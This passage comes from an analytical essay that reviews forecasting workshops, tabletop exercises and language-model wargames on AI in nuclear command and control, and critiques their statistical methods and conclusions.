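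Derek Koehler reviewed this research in "Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment" (*Psychological Bulletin*, 1991) and argued more broadly that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to make them more confident that it is true. While they assume it, they see the problem in its terms, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and search for more evidence that supports it. Participants who suspend disbelief in a scenario are doing much the same thing. If Koehler is right, they can follow the instructions perfectly, never confuse the premise with a prediction, and still come out believing in it a little more.

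The obvious remedy, having people work through several incompatible futures as IST's design allows, can introduce a different error. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, had experts imagine many possible scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib's summary (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158 per cent. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for things that did not happen. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, made the largest errors when they specialised in the country in question. Dogmatic experts dismissed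 the odd scenarios, which protected them from this error.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Quebec voted to stay in Canada by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if a few voters in every hundred had decided differently, the foxes' forecasts might have looked accurate. But probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens to Canada. Dividing each by 1.58 brings the total to 100 per cent, so that 40 per cent becomes about 25, though this assumes that the exercise inflated every outcome in the same proportion. Participants at a workshop like IST's could easily make the same mistake by giving the four worlds 40, 45, 30 and 35 per cent. That adds up to 150 per cent, even without counting the chance that 2030 resembles none of them.

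Some evidence also favours scenarios. People tend to be overconfident, and when asked for a range that will contain some future quantity, they usually give one that is too narrow. Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, argued in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1993 that scenarios counter this bias with another, because the vividness that makes people overrate a story also makes them take seriously a future they would have dismissed. In his experiments, business students tended to widen their ranges after working with scenarios. Later, in a large forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community, Tetlock's team trained some volunteers to use scenarios, who then predicted better than untrained volunteers. However, the training included a warning against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, and volunteers trained in probability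 did better still.

These findings fit together reasonably well if imagining an outcome makes people think it more likely, because whether that improves their estimate depends on where they started. A budget official who has never considered that software might cause a nuclear alert could benefit from a higher estimate. Most people who accept an invitation to a workshop on AI and nuclear weapons have already given the possibility a good deal of thought, so raising their estimates is more likely to reduce accuracy. IST didn't ask for probabilities, which keeps inflated estimates out of its notes but doesn't prevent participants from forming them.

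### Forecasts that take the crisis as given

A conditional forecast takes the scenario as given, so nobody has to judge how likely it is. The most thorough attempt to make such forecasts about nuclear war is the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study of three one-day workshops that the think tank ran in 2024. The first, in Washington, was about a conflict between the United States and North Korea; the second, in London, was about Russia; and the third, at Stanford, was about China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters with strong track records. In all, 36 people took part, two of them more than once.

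Participants received four one-page scenarios before each workshop. Each was set in 2029, during a crisis that had already killed 25 people. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise and misses. American and South Korean aircraft destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers, and North Korea then hits the air base meant for the warheads, killing 13 more people. A separate list of assumptions covered each side's forces and policies. It deliberately left out some details, such as which party governed in Washington, so participants had to allow for these unknowns in their estimates. The Carnegie team published the full set in *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025) for others to reuse.

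The participants then estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each of these thresholds to the next:

| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The crisis in the scenario, with 25 deaths |
| 1 | 100 additional deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
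| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Participants could also add probabilities of skipping thresholds, such as going straight from an alert to an attack on a US state. "Use" meant any detonation outside a state's own territory, including a test over the open sea. Participants wrote down their estimates privately and discussed how a crisis might escalate without revealing their numbers, so that nobody would anchor on a confident neighbour's estimate. Multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the results gave each person's probability of a nuclear war.

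The estimates varied so widely that the team could not say whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China or Russia. For one of the Chinese scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of an attack on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. The team attributes this to real disagreement about escalation and denies that it is an artefact of forecasting. That is probably too strong, because some of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance puts the chance of war at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1 per cent chance puts it at one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step, which is already large, becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about war. The team also reports that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after practising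 them.

Previous studies had found subject experts more pessimistic than skilled forecasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* describes a survey in which superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. Experts gave about 5 per cent and the public 10 per cent. The Carnegie workshops found no relationship between expertise and estimates, but there were so few participants, and their estimates varied so much, that a modest gap between the groups would not have been detectable. However, nuclear experts expected a conflict to develop quickly, and some said that a one-year limit would hardly change their answers. Forecasters mostly expected it to take longer and said that such a limit would lower their estimates.

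In discussion, participants stressed how hard it was to say how a crisis would escalate, but they gave estimates that were much more confident. The thresholds allow 16 routes to an attack on a US state, so someone with no idea which was most likely would give each about 6 per cent. Assuming such an attack took place, participants' estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 per cent chance that it would follow the route they considered most likely. They disagreed about which route that was, with between five and eight different favourites for each scenario. Each person seems to have had one story of how the war would go and to have given little weight to the others. The form may have encouraged this, since participants had to fill in the single steps and could leave the shortcuts blank. The Carnegie Endowment team looked for such an effect among those who had filled in at least one shortcut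 and found no sign of it.

People who disagree widely about the overall probability of an attack can still agree on where to intervene. For each step, the team calculated how much a 1 per cent cut in its probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. Cuts to the last steps had the largest effect at all three workshops, but participants had few practical ideas for making those steps less likely. Early alerts looked like a more promising place to intervene. The participants' figures implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before the additional deaths reached 100.

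### What anyone can check these numbers against

In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02 per cent and the lowest was about four million times smaller, according to the Carnegie team. No bomb fell that month, but we can learn almost nothing from that about who was right, because all eight had said that a bomb was extremely unlikely.

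Conditional forecasts about nuclear crises are even harder to score, because most of the crises will never occur. Even if they did, many would be needed to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. If one forecaster gives each crisis a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use and another gives it 0.1 per cent, a peaceful ending is less than 1 per cent more likely under the second forecast than under the first (0.999 against 0.99). It would take about 250 peaceful crises in a row to favour the second forecaster by ten to one, and only a handful of past crises have come anywhere near nuclear use.

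Some checks on these estimates are still possible. Governments have put nuclear forces on alert several times, so historians can compare estimates of how likely that step is with a short historical record. A forecaster's results on ordinary political questions are some evidence of skill, although nobody knows how well that skill carries over to events this rare. Anyone can also check whether a set of estimates is internally consistent.

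*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) gives estimates that can be checked for consistency. It draws on two forecasting workshops and puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 per cent. The estimate is 3.4 per cent if the United States stations nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 per cent if it doesn't. The overall figure has to be an average of the other two, weighted by the chance that the weapons are stationed there. That implies a chance of about 9 per cent, although the published figures are rounded, so anything from 4 to 13 per cent would fit. The estimates are therefore consistent, but they may still be inaccurate. The Carnegie team advises giving such estimates to one significant figure, or only to the nearest power of ten, and its own results support that advice.

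The conditional figures alone can't establish Hu and colleagues' claim that the deployment of American weapons is the biggest amplifier of risk. The United States would be most likely to send nuclear weapons during a grave crisis, perhaps after an attack on Taiwan, and such a crisis is dangerous even without them. Hospital patients likewise die more often than people at home, but few of them die because they went to hospital. A workshop that asked for the chance of war with and without AI in missile warning would face the same problem, because the governments that rush to install it may be the ones that already feel most threatened.

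### Linking a distant world to early signs

Before his online workshop, in which participants built their own worlds, Scoblic worked with Tetlock on a way to use scenarios and forecasts together. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue that scenarios cover such a wide range of futures that officials can't tell which one to prepare for. Forecasters, they say, do well on narrow questions about the next year or so, but at three to five years even the best come close to guessing. Scoblic and Tetlock propose deriving from each scenario a set of short-term questions whose answers would indicate whether the world is moving towards it.

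Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI make nuclear command less stable?" fails this test. The questions in a cluster should also differ, so that no single event carries too much weight. Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the early 1960s, but an analyst who has a scenario in mind tends to see signs of it everywhere, and a precise question leaves less room for that. Forecasts can also change before an event happens, which gives officials earlier warning.

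Scoblic and Tetlock tried the idea on four scenarios that RAND had written for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", their sample questions included whether China would control the island of Itu Aba, which Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. The answer to both was no, but these answers were little evidence about 2050, because a careful forecaster would have expected them even if China was on its way to triumph. A useful indicator has to be much more likely in one scenario than in the others.

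The signs below are for the AI Stability Zone. All the percentages are invented.

| Question | Chance of a yes if the world is heading for the AI Stability Zone | Chance of a yes if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Will China and the United States publish a joint text by the end of 2027 that limits what AI may do in nuclear warning or targeting? | 60% | 10% |
| Will China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States vote during 2027 for a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems? | 30% | 10% |
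| Will a nuclear-armed state officially announce by the end of 2028 that an error by machine-learning software contributed to a change in its alert level? | 30% | 5% |

The wording of the first question excludes the two governments' 2024 statement and the agreement reported in November 2026, since neither set limits specific to nuclear warning or targeting. Suppose an analyst gives the AI Stability Zone a 10 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, this rises to 40 per cent if the text appears and falls to about 5 per cent if it hasn't appeared by the end of 2027. The analyst's figures imply a 15 per cent chance of the text appearing. If a panel of good forecasters puts that chance at 30 per cent, and the analyst trusts them, the chance of the AI Stability Zone rises to about 15 per cent before anything is signed.

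The second question builds on the vote of December 2025, when no nuclear-weapon state supported such a resolution. It is easy to settle but partly repeats the first, because better relations between China and the United States would make a yes to both more likely. An analyst who treated two yeses as independent evidence would count that improvement twice. The third question is whether a government will admit that its software made a mistake, which was the easiest step to miss in the invented path. A yes would be striking, but a no could mean either that no such error had occurred or that somebody had concealed it.

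A clairvoyant could also say what software the Chinese rocket force has installed, but the organisers of a forecasting tournament have to settle their questions from public sources. Those sources reveal plenty about what governments sign and announce but very little about what their warning systems do, so a cluster of questions for the AI Stability Zone will track its strict rules much better than its deep integration of AI.

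## What have exercises on AI and nuclear weapons found?

Since 2023, several organisations have run exercises on AI and nuclear weapons and published the results. Most exercises were small, and some organisers collected no quantitative data, so the value of each result depends heavily on who played and what the organisers told them beforehand.

### Trust in people and in machines

One of the first exercises was BOUNDAR(ies), a tabletop game that Wehsener and colleagues describe in a February 2023 report. Players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries, and the designers gave AI a larger role as the game went on. At first, governments were only beginning to add AI to their nuclear systems, and a rival tried to keep up. Then software merged several streams of intelligence into one, and an algorithm used the result to advise the leader. An adversary attacked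 that algorithm, and in the last round the designers added targeting to the algorithm's functions.

The players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. Wehsener and colleagues call this perhaps their most pronounced result, but they didn't measure the difference, and they suggest that future research should. Researchers could give half the players a warning from a human analyst and the other half an identically worded warning from an algorithm. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the players simply disliked what the machine told them.

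Some players argued that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overrate human intelligence reports too. The players distrusted the software themselves but worried that automation bias would lead real leaders to trust it too much. Leaders could react differently from the players, who were there to question the software and had AI researchers beside them, while a leader in a crisis might see only its conclusion.

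The two groups differed over how realistic the invented systems were, which the policy experts couldn't judge, and they also used the same words differently. Researchers use "explainable AI" to mean a set of techniques for tracing how a model reached its output, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model reached it. An official who asks for an explainable warning system might therefore receive a chart of which inputs mattered most, when she wanted an expert she could question.

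The players' objections depended on what a tool was for. They had few problems with CasX, an invented algorithm for reducing casualties, but argued a good deal about DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. Technical participants thought using an algorithm to suggest ideas for people to check was more defensible than using it to confirm ideas people already had. Some players wanted to leave the systems running in a crisis to see how accurate they were, without acting on the output. Ignoring the output may be hard, because advisers can't easily forget a warning they have seen.

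One exercise is enough to show that a misunderstanding can happen, and the confusion over "explainable" would be worth fixing even if it arose only once. Measuring how often officials misunderstand engineers, or how much less they trust a machine, requires larger and more controlled studies. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends such studies, in the form of experimental wargames simple enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times. It also cites an IST tabletop exercise as useful work of a different kind.

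### One significant difference in six

CSIS attempted such an experiment in early 2023 and published it in June 2024. Its 29 players advised Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing except for the information about Purple State's AI. One group learned that Purple State had roughly as much AI as Green State, and the other learned only that Purple State had some.

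Each player first chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second round, Purple State struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green State's advisers. In the third, it attacked Green State itself, including its early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The designers had scripted these moves, which kept the groups comparable but meant that Purple State would escalate however restrained the players were.

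| Round | What CSIS compared | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses | Not significant |
| 1 | How forceful those responses were | Not significant |
| 2 and 3 | Which part of the rival's military network to attack | Not significant |
| 2 | Players' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation | Not significant |
| 3 | The same estimates after the wider attack | Not significant |
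| 3 | Military response to the wider attack | Significant: stronger when the rival's AI was unknown |

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. In the last row, players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes that left a way out. Those who didn't know chose heavier strikes, though still with conventional weapons, and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS suggests that governments might escalate by accident when they test a rival to find out what its systems can do.

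That hypothesis is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Six independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one significant difference when no real differences exist (1 − 0.95⁶). The same people supplied all the answers, so these six comparisons weren't independent and the figure is only a rough guide. A second group of players would test the hypothesis much better than further analysis of the first.

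The five null results need even more care because the groups had only 14 and 15 people. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With groups this small, they have that chance only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/15), or 1.04, standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of individual answers around the average. A correction for small samples raises the minimum to about 1.1.

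Players rated the nuclear risk on a scale from 1 to 6, where 2 meant a limited conventional clash and 3 meant conventional strikes on nuclear forces. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, CSIS could have reliably detected a difference between the group averages only if it was larger than one point. If the uncertainty about AI had shifted ratings by half a point, CSIS would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the shift. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have taken about 64 players in each group.

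Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the 29 players as independent observations when they had talked to each other. If a retired general convinces six colleagues to attack the rival's missile launchers, CSIS records seven answers but has learned little more than one person's opinion. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is how similar answers are within a group, from 0 to 1. With four rooms of about seven players and a modest r of 0.2, the 29 players would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The smallest reliably detectable difference would then be about 1.6 standard deviations. If there were only two rooms, nobody could separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of who was in each room.

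The same caution applies to a pattern that CSIS found within the first round. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose a middling level of force in 36 per cent of their responses, compared with 60 per cent among those who didn't. These percentages come from fewer than 40 choices in each group, and each player made several of them.

The larger problem is CSIS's conclusion that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The rival had AI in both conditions. The experiment compared knowing about that AI with not knowing, so it could not show whether a crisis with AI is more dangerous than one without it. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and that future games should include a rival with no AI and a rival with more of it, so the advice to "stop worrying about Skynet" was premature.

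The players' conversations may be more useful than the statistics, because military planners can examine the ideas raised without knowing how many of the 29 players held them. Some players pointed out that an attack on a rival's communications could leave its algorithms working from old data, making bad advice worse. Others wanted to slow the crisis by disrupting the systems that help leaders decide, but hesitated to attack data centres because they often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications.

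### Counting teams instead of players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger experiment, a wargame about cyberattacks on NC3 rather than AI. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people played it in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Bangkok and Bergen. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country whose equally strong neighbour had seized one of its regions. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

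The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. In the first, the team had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. In the second, the team had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. In the third the team had both, and in the fourth it had neither. Each team wrote one plan, which counted as one result, so a persuasive player could sway only that result.

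| Briefing | Teams in the second scenario | Share that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | 0% |

These percentages correspond to about eight teams, all of which had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams with the exploit is about 0.4 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the CSIS games, though it depends on eight decisions.

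Vulnerable teams were mostly more cautious, although many scholars had argued that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to use them first. One player on these teams doubted whether the country's deterrent was real. Teams with the exploit were bolder, and many combined it with conventional attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

Vulnerability was also dangerous because it led some teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to propose automating the launch, so that they could still retaliate. Nobody had told them to automate it. This is probably the finding most relevant to AI, because it suggests that a government might automate out of fear of being cut off from its forces, regardless of how much it trusts the software. Nobody in this experiment had an AI tool for finding mobile missiles, so it is only a reasonable guess that such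 a tool would embolden leaders as the exploit did.

Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that if even this one changed nothing, they could rule out cyber weapons as important. We can therefore learn little about real crises from the size of the effect. Players also brought their own beliefs to the game. In the second scenario, about 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, which made the exploit's effect harder to measure.

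Recruiting so many players also meant accepting less expertise. Only 16 per cent described themselves as having technical or policy expertise in nuclear matters, and some were students, whereas CSIS used only experienced national security professionals. The 580 players were also grouped into teams, which leaves fewer units to compare. By the formula used above for the CSIS games, a comparison of 24 teams with 24 others can reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is still large.

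### The same crisis three times

In a simulation by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, the participants worked with AI themselves. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a "digital twin", a software model of a nuclear crisis that groups could play repeatedly. The participants were strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals from the network's younger generation.

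Every group played three rounds in the same order. The first used only ordinary diplomacy and intelligence. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added AI-generated warnings about points where bias might enter a decision. The warnings didn't recommend a course of action.

Because each group played every round, a cautious group was compared with itself rather than with a reckless one. But the rounds came in a fixed order, so by the third, the players had already been through the same crisis twice. Suppose that a group makes six errors the first time and one fewer with each replay, that the disruptive technologies add three errors, and that the warnings do nothing. The group will make six errors, then eight, then seven. An observer would credit the warnings with the drop from eight to seven, when it was due to practice.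 Tiredness could also hide a real benefit of the warnings by adding errors in the third round.

Organisers normally deal with this by varying the order of the rounds, but that wouldn't be enough here because a group that has seen the warnings can't forget them before the next round. It would be better to have some groups play the third round with warnings and others without. Pogrebna and Paul don't report how many people took part or how the results differed between rounds, so readers can't estimate how large any of these effects might have been.

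Their most interesting finding is that people trusted AI selectively. Groups were reassured when the software agreed with them. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. They tended to set its output aside when it disagreed, and few asked what the model had assumed or what data it lacked. In BOUNDAR(ies), the players' distrust of machines seemed more general.

However, overruling a machine that disagrees isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose an adviser is 80 per cent sure that an alert is false, and a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time classifies it as an attack. By Bayes' rule, she should still be about 63 per cent sure that it is false. If the tool had agreed with her, she should be about 90 per cent sure. She sensibly keeps her opinion in both cases, but an observer who sees only her decisions might conclude that she listens to the machine only when it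 agrees. To detect bias, the organisers would have to ask her how likely the alert is to be false before and after she sees the output. She would be biased if agreement raised her estimate to 99 per cent or disagreement left it at 80.

Much of the evidence for selective trust is also what participants said real leaders would do, rather than what the groups did. Pogrebna and Paul write in their summary that trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective". That wording is too strong for a mixture of observation and opinion.

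The report on the simulation lists seven biases and acknowledges that some came up before the simulation began. One is "inherent bad faith", the assumption that an adversary's peaceful gestures are a trick. Participants were already citing *maskirovka*, the Russian tradition of military deception, and many took for granted that any conciliatory signal would be insincere. The organisers had invited participants to look for biases, and the ones they named closely match those in the existing literature, so the simulation may have illustrated these biases well but did not discover them.

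### Did participants discover it, or had they already read it?

The same doubt arises about the April 2025 workshop of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (IST, December 2025) listed three takeaways from the workshop. IST also published the handout that participants worked from, so readers can compare the takeaways with it.

| Takeaway (December 2025) | What participants had read in April |
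|---|---|
| Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions | Human oversight and transparency support the AI Stability Zone; in Human-Controlled Stability, each country defines a "critical function" differently |
| Experts urgently need wargames designed for AI in NC3, to test decision-support tools under stress | Nothing comparable |
| No existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of military AI, let alone AI in NC3 | Checking compliance is difficult in Human-Controlled Stability, and Asymmetric Instability has no means of doing so; no mention of certification |

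The first takeaway was almost entirely in the Institute for Security and Technology's handout, and the third was partly in it. In the scenarios, verification mostly means checking whether other countries keep their promises. Certification means establishing that a system is fit for use before anyone relies on it, which a government has to do even if it has no rivals. Participants, or the staff who summarised their discussions, seem to have added the idea of certification.

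The call for wargames is new by this test, though it may not have been new to the participants. Shanahan, who spoke at lunch, has argued elsewhere that exercises are crucial. One would also expect an organisation that runs exercises to recommend them. Neither point makes the recommendation wrong, and the small samples in the CSIS games are a good argument for it.

The first takeaway, that transparency helps, repeats the exercise's premise but can still be true. Sixty informed people had a day to reject it, and there were reasons to do so. In 2023, participants in BOUNDAR(ies) had pointed out that a government that shares its testing methods may help an adversary improve its own systems. The takeaway deserves some weight if the April groups considered that argument and still favoured transparency. IST has published the conclusion without the arguments, so readers can't tell whether the groups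 did this or whether nobody raised the objection and they merely agreed with the handout.

To check which takeaways came from the discussion, organisers could give the handout to two or three specialists who won't attend, ask them to predict the takeaways, and seal their predictions before the workshop. Any takeaway the specialists failed to predict may well have come from the discussion. The check would take each specialist perhaps an hour.

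IST's first account of the workshop, published nineteen days after it, included some less predictable points. Philip Reiner, its chief executive, said that military purchasing couldn't keep up with innovation, and that NC3 operators were reluctant to build in powerful new tools because they didn't trust them and doubted the quality of the data. Reiner was drawing on IST's other work as well as the workshop, so it is unclear how much of this came from participants. Governments hold back from AI for similar reasons in only one of the handout's four worlds. Unfortunately, the December takeaways omit the operators' distrust, which matches what the players in BOUNDAR(ies) expressed and bears directly on how fast integration will go.

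The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has since moved to a second phase, with an executive committee and four working groups on competition, views from other countries, technical development and governance. In *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts*, IST promises final recommendations by late 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December. They would not independently confirm the workshop's findings, because four of the committee's eight members, Robert Kehler, Rebecca Hersman, Todd Sriver and Shanahan, spoke at or took part in the April workshop or the dinner before it.

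*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a scenario exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also held, in Geneva on 18 February 2026, with diplomats, policy experts and technologists on how leaders of nuclear-armed states could communicate in a crisis. According to IST's *Reinvigorating Crisis Communications in an Era of Emerging Technologies* (2026), Reiner and Eric Grosse, a former head of security at Google, held an online conversation beforehand to brief participants on the need for secure and resilient links between leaders. If participants then agreed that leaders need such links, that would be weak evidence. A judgement about which kind of link would fail first, or which government would refuse to use one, would be more informative.

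### Language models as players

The kind of wargames IST wants would need many players. If AI advice doubled the share of teams that use nuclear weapons, from 10 to 20 per cent, an experiment would need about 200 teams with the advice and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At five players a team, that makes 2,000 people, more than three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited in two years. Some researchers have tried using language models instead, because they can play at any time and have no travel costs.

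*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes the exercise that supplied data for the Heritage Foundation's runs of GPT-5.1. In October 2025, 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and think-tank experts played Azure Dragon, a tabletop exercise about a nuclear war between the United States and China over Taiwan. GPT-5.1 then replayed four versions of the conflict 100 times each, controlling both countries.

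In the baseline version, China won 32 per cent of the runs and the United States won 21 per cent. When the United States had more short- and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region, it won 35 per cent and China won 19 per cent. Keay and Peters recommend that the United States build up these weapons.

With 100 runs of each version, the 14-point rise in American victories has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If Heritage had run each version 10,000 times and obtained the same percentages, the margin would be about one point. But the extra runs would not provide any new evidence about whether Chinese leaders would back down when faced with more American weapons.

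Keay and Peters wanted to test and substantiate a theory that limited nuclear war can settle into "optimal instability", in which both sides are tempted to escalate but have strong reasons not to go all the way. But they put the theory into the model's prompt and then sorted the results into the theory's categories. A model that has been told how nuclear wars unfold can hardly provide an independent test of the theory, whereas IST's participants could at least have objected to what their handout said.

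Some of the numbers need correcting as well. Keay and Peters report an all-out nuclear exchange in 13.7 per cent of the runs in which the United States used nuclear weapons first, which is impossible with exactly 100 runs. Perhaps they left some runs out. They also describe the United States as roughly 50 per cent less likely to win than China in the baseline, although 21 is only about a third less than 32. They do link to the data for all four versions, so other researchers can look for the explanation.

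*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) shows how much the set-up of an exercise can affect its outcome. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had language models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They expected escalation because Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations. Instead, the countries avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, but the models again avoided war. The exercise led to nuclear use only when they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

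They suspect that the goals a designer sets cause the escalation, whereas other researchers blame the model or the texts it learned from. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They admit they don't know which change mattered. They propose running one fixed version of a model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the menu separately. This would be a good use of repetition because the question is about the model.

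Repetition can't remove a bias present in every run. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Human players are biased too, but their biases vary more, so some of their errors cancel out when researchers recruit more people. Even so, 29 people with careers in American national security probably share many assumptions. Using several models would help somewhat, although models that learned from much of the same writing about deterrence may make the same mistakes.

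A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. This is harder to check in nuclear crises because there are so few real cases to compare. A model that always de-escalates might be weighing its options or repeating the course of the Cuban missile crisis.

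League and Dawson argue that researchers should study how models play even so, because future decisions will probably come from people and AI working together. This is a strong argument, since a model's tendencies become part of the crisis if a president's staff consult it. Running the model a thousand times is a good way to find out how often it recommends a strike, but it won't show what the staff do with the recommendation. The players in BOUNDAR(ies) discounted such advice, and those in the European simulation seem to have accepted it mainly when they already agreed, so researchers would still have to give the model's recommendations to human teams and count what they decide.

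## How much do the missing secrets matter to the conclusions?

Many questions in an unclassified workshop have answers that no secret is likely to change, and even a secret that would change the answer may not change what a government should do. A critic can still dismiss almost any finding by saying that people with access to the real systems know better, and sometimes the critic will be right.

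### Which questions depend on secrets

| Typical workshop question | Could a secret change the answer? | The secret that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Would false data from an attacker fool this missile-warning system? | Yes | Its design and test results |
| Does China use machine learning in its missile warning? | Yes | Intelligence on Chinese systems |
| Would AI let planners update target lists much faster? | Yes | How long they take now |
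| Would AI-assisted warning give a president more time to decide? | Partly | How the minutes are spent today |
| Could governments verify a ban on AI in targeting? | Partly | What their intelligence agencies can detect |
| Would leaders trust an AI warning more than their staff do? | Mostly not | How leaders have behaved in secret drills |
| Do officials and engineers mean the same thing by "human control"? | Mostly not | Any classified definition |
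| How much extra risk of accidental war is a stronger deterrent worth? | No | None |

The missing secrets matter more for conclusions about a particular system than for conclusions about a type of software. Researchers have published many ways to fool image-recognition software, so a group can safely conclude that an attacker could fool software of that kind. But whether a particular attack would fool a particular system depends on how engineers trained the system, which other sensors it uses and whether somebody has fixed the weakness. The same attack could work on one system and fail on another that looks identical to an outsider.

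A group can't work out by reasoning what the Chinese rocket force has installed. For targeting, the missing fact is how long planners now need to change a target. If they need 12 hours and software cuts this to one, the effect on a crisis could be large, but if they already need only 20 minutes, it would probably be small.

Outsiders can study how AI might affect the time a president has to decide, but only someone who knows the real procedures can say how many minutes are available. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2025, some participants worried that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would use up any minutes it saved. Researchers can test that by timing ordinary people as they make decisions.

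Conclusions about verification also depend partly on the missing secrets. A group can reject the claim that cryptographic proofs are enough, since they can't reveal an undeclared program, but without classified information it can't tell whether a spy or an intercepted message would.

Some participants at the same meeting thought that national leaders, being older, would be slow to trust AI, while others said that leaders often accept it more readily than the people below them. We could learn more about this from an experiment with former ministers and their former staff than from any system design. Records of serving leaders in secret drills would be better still, which is why the table entry is "mostly not" rather than "no".

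To test whether officials and engineers mean the same thing by "human control", an organiser could give 20 of each the same ten invented cases and ask which ones count. A classified directive might define the term, and the people who work under it might already agree among themselves, but that wouldn't change any disagreement the organiser found among the participants.

The last question is about values. An officer with every clearance may know better than anyone how large the two risks are, but has no special authority on how a country should trade one off against the other.

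### When a secret is worth knowing

A secret fact matters to a decision only if learning it could change the best choice. Decision analysts use this principle to put a value on information. Suppose a government must allow or restrict an AI warning tool. The tool may be sound, or it may be brittle, meaning it does well in ordinary tests but fails in unfamiliar conditions. The government puts the chance of brittleness at 30 per cent. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

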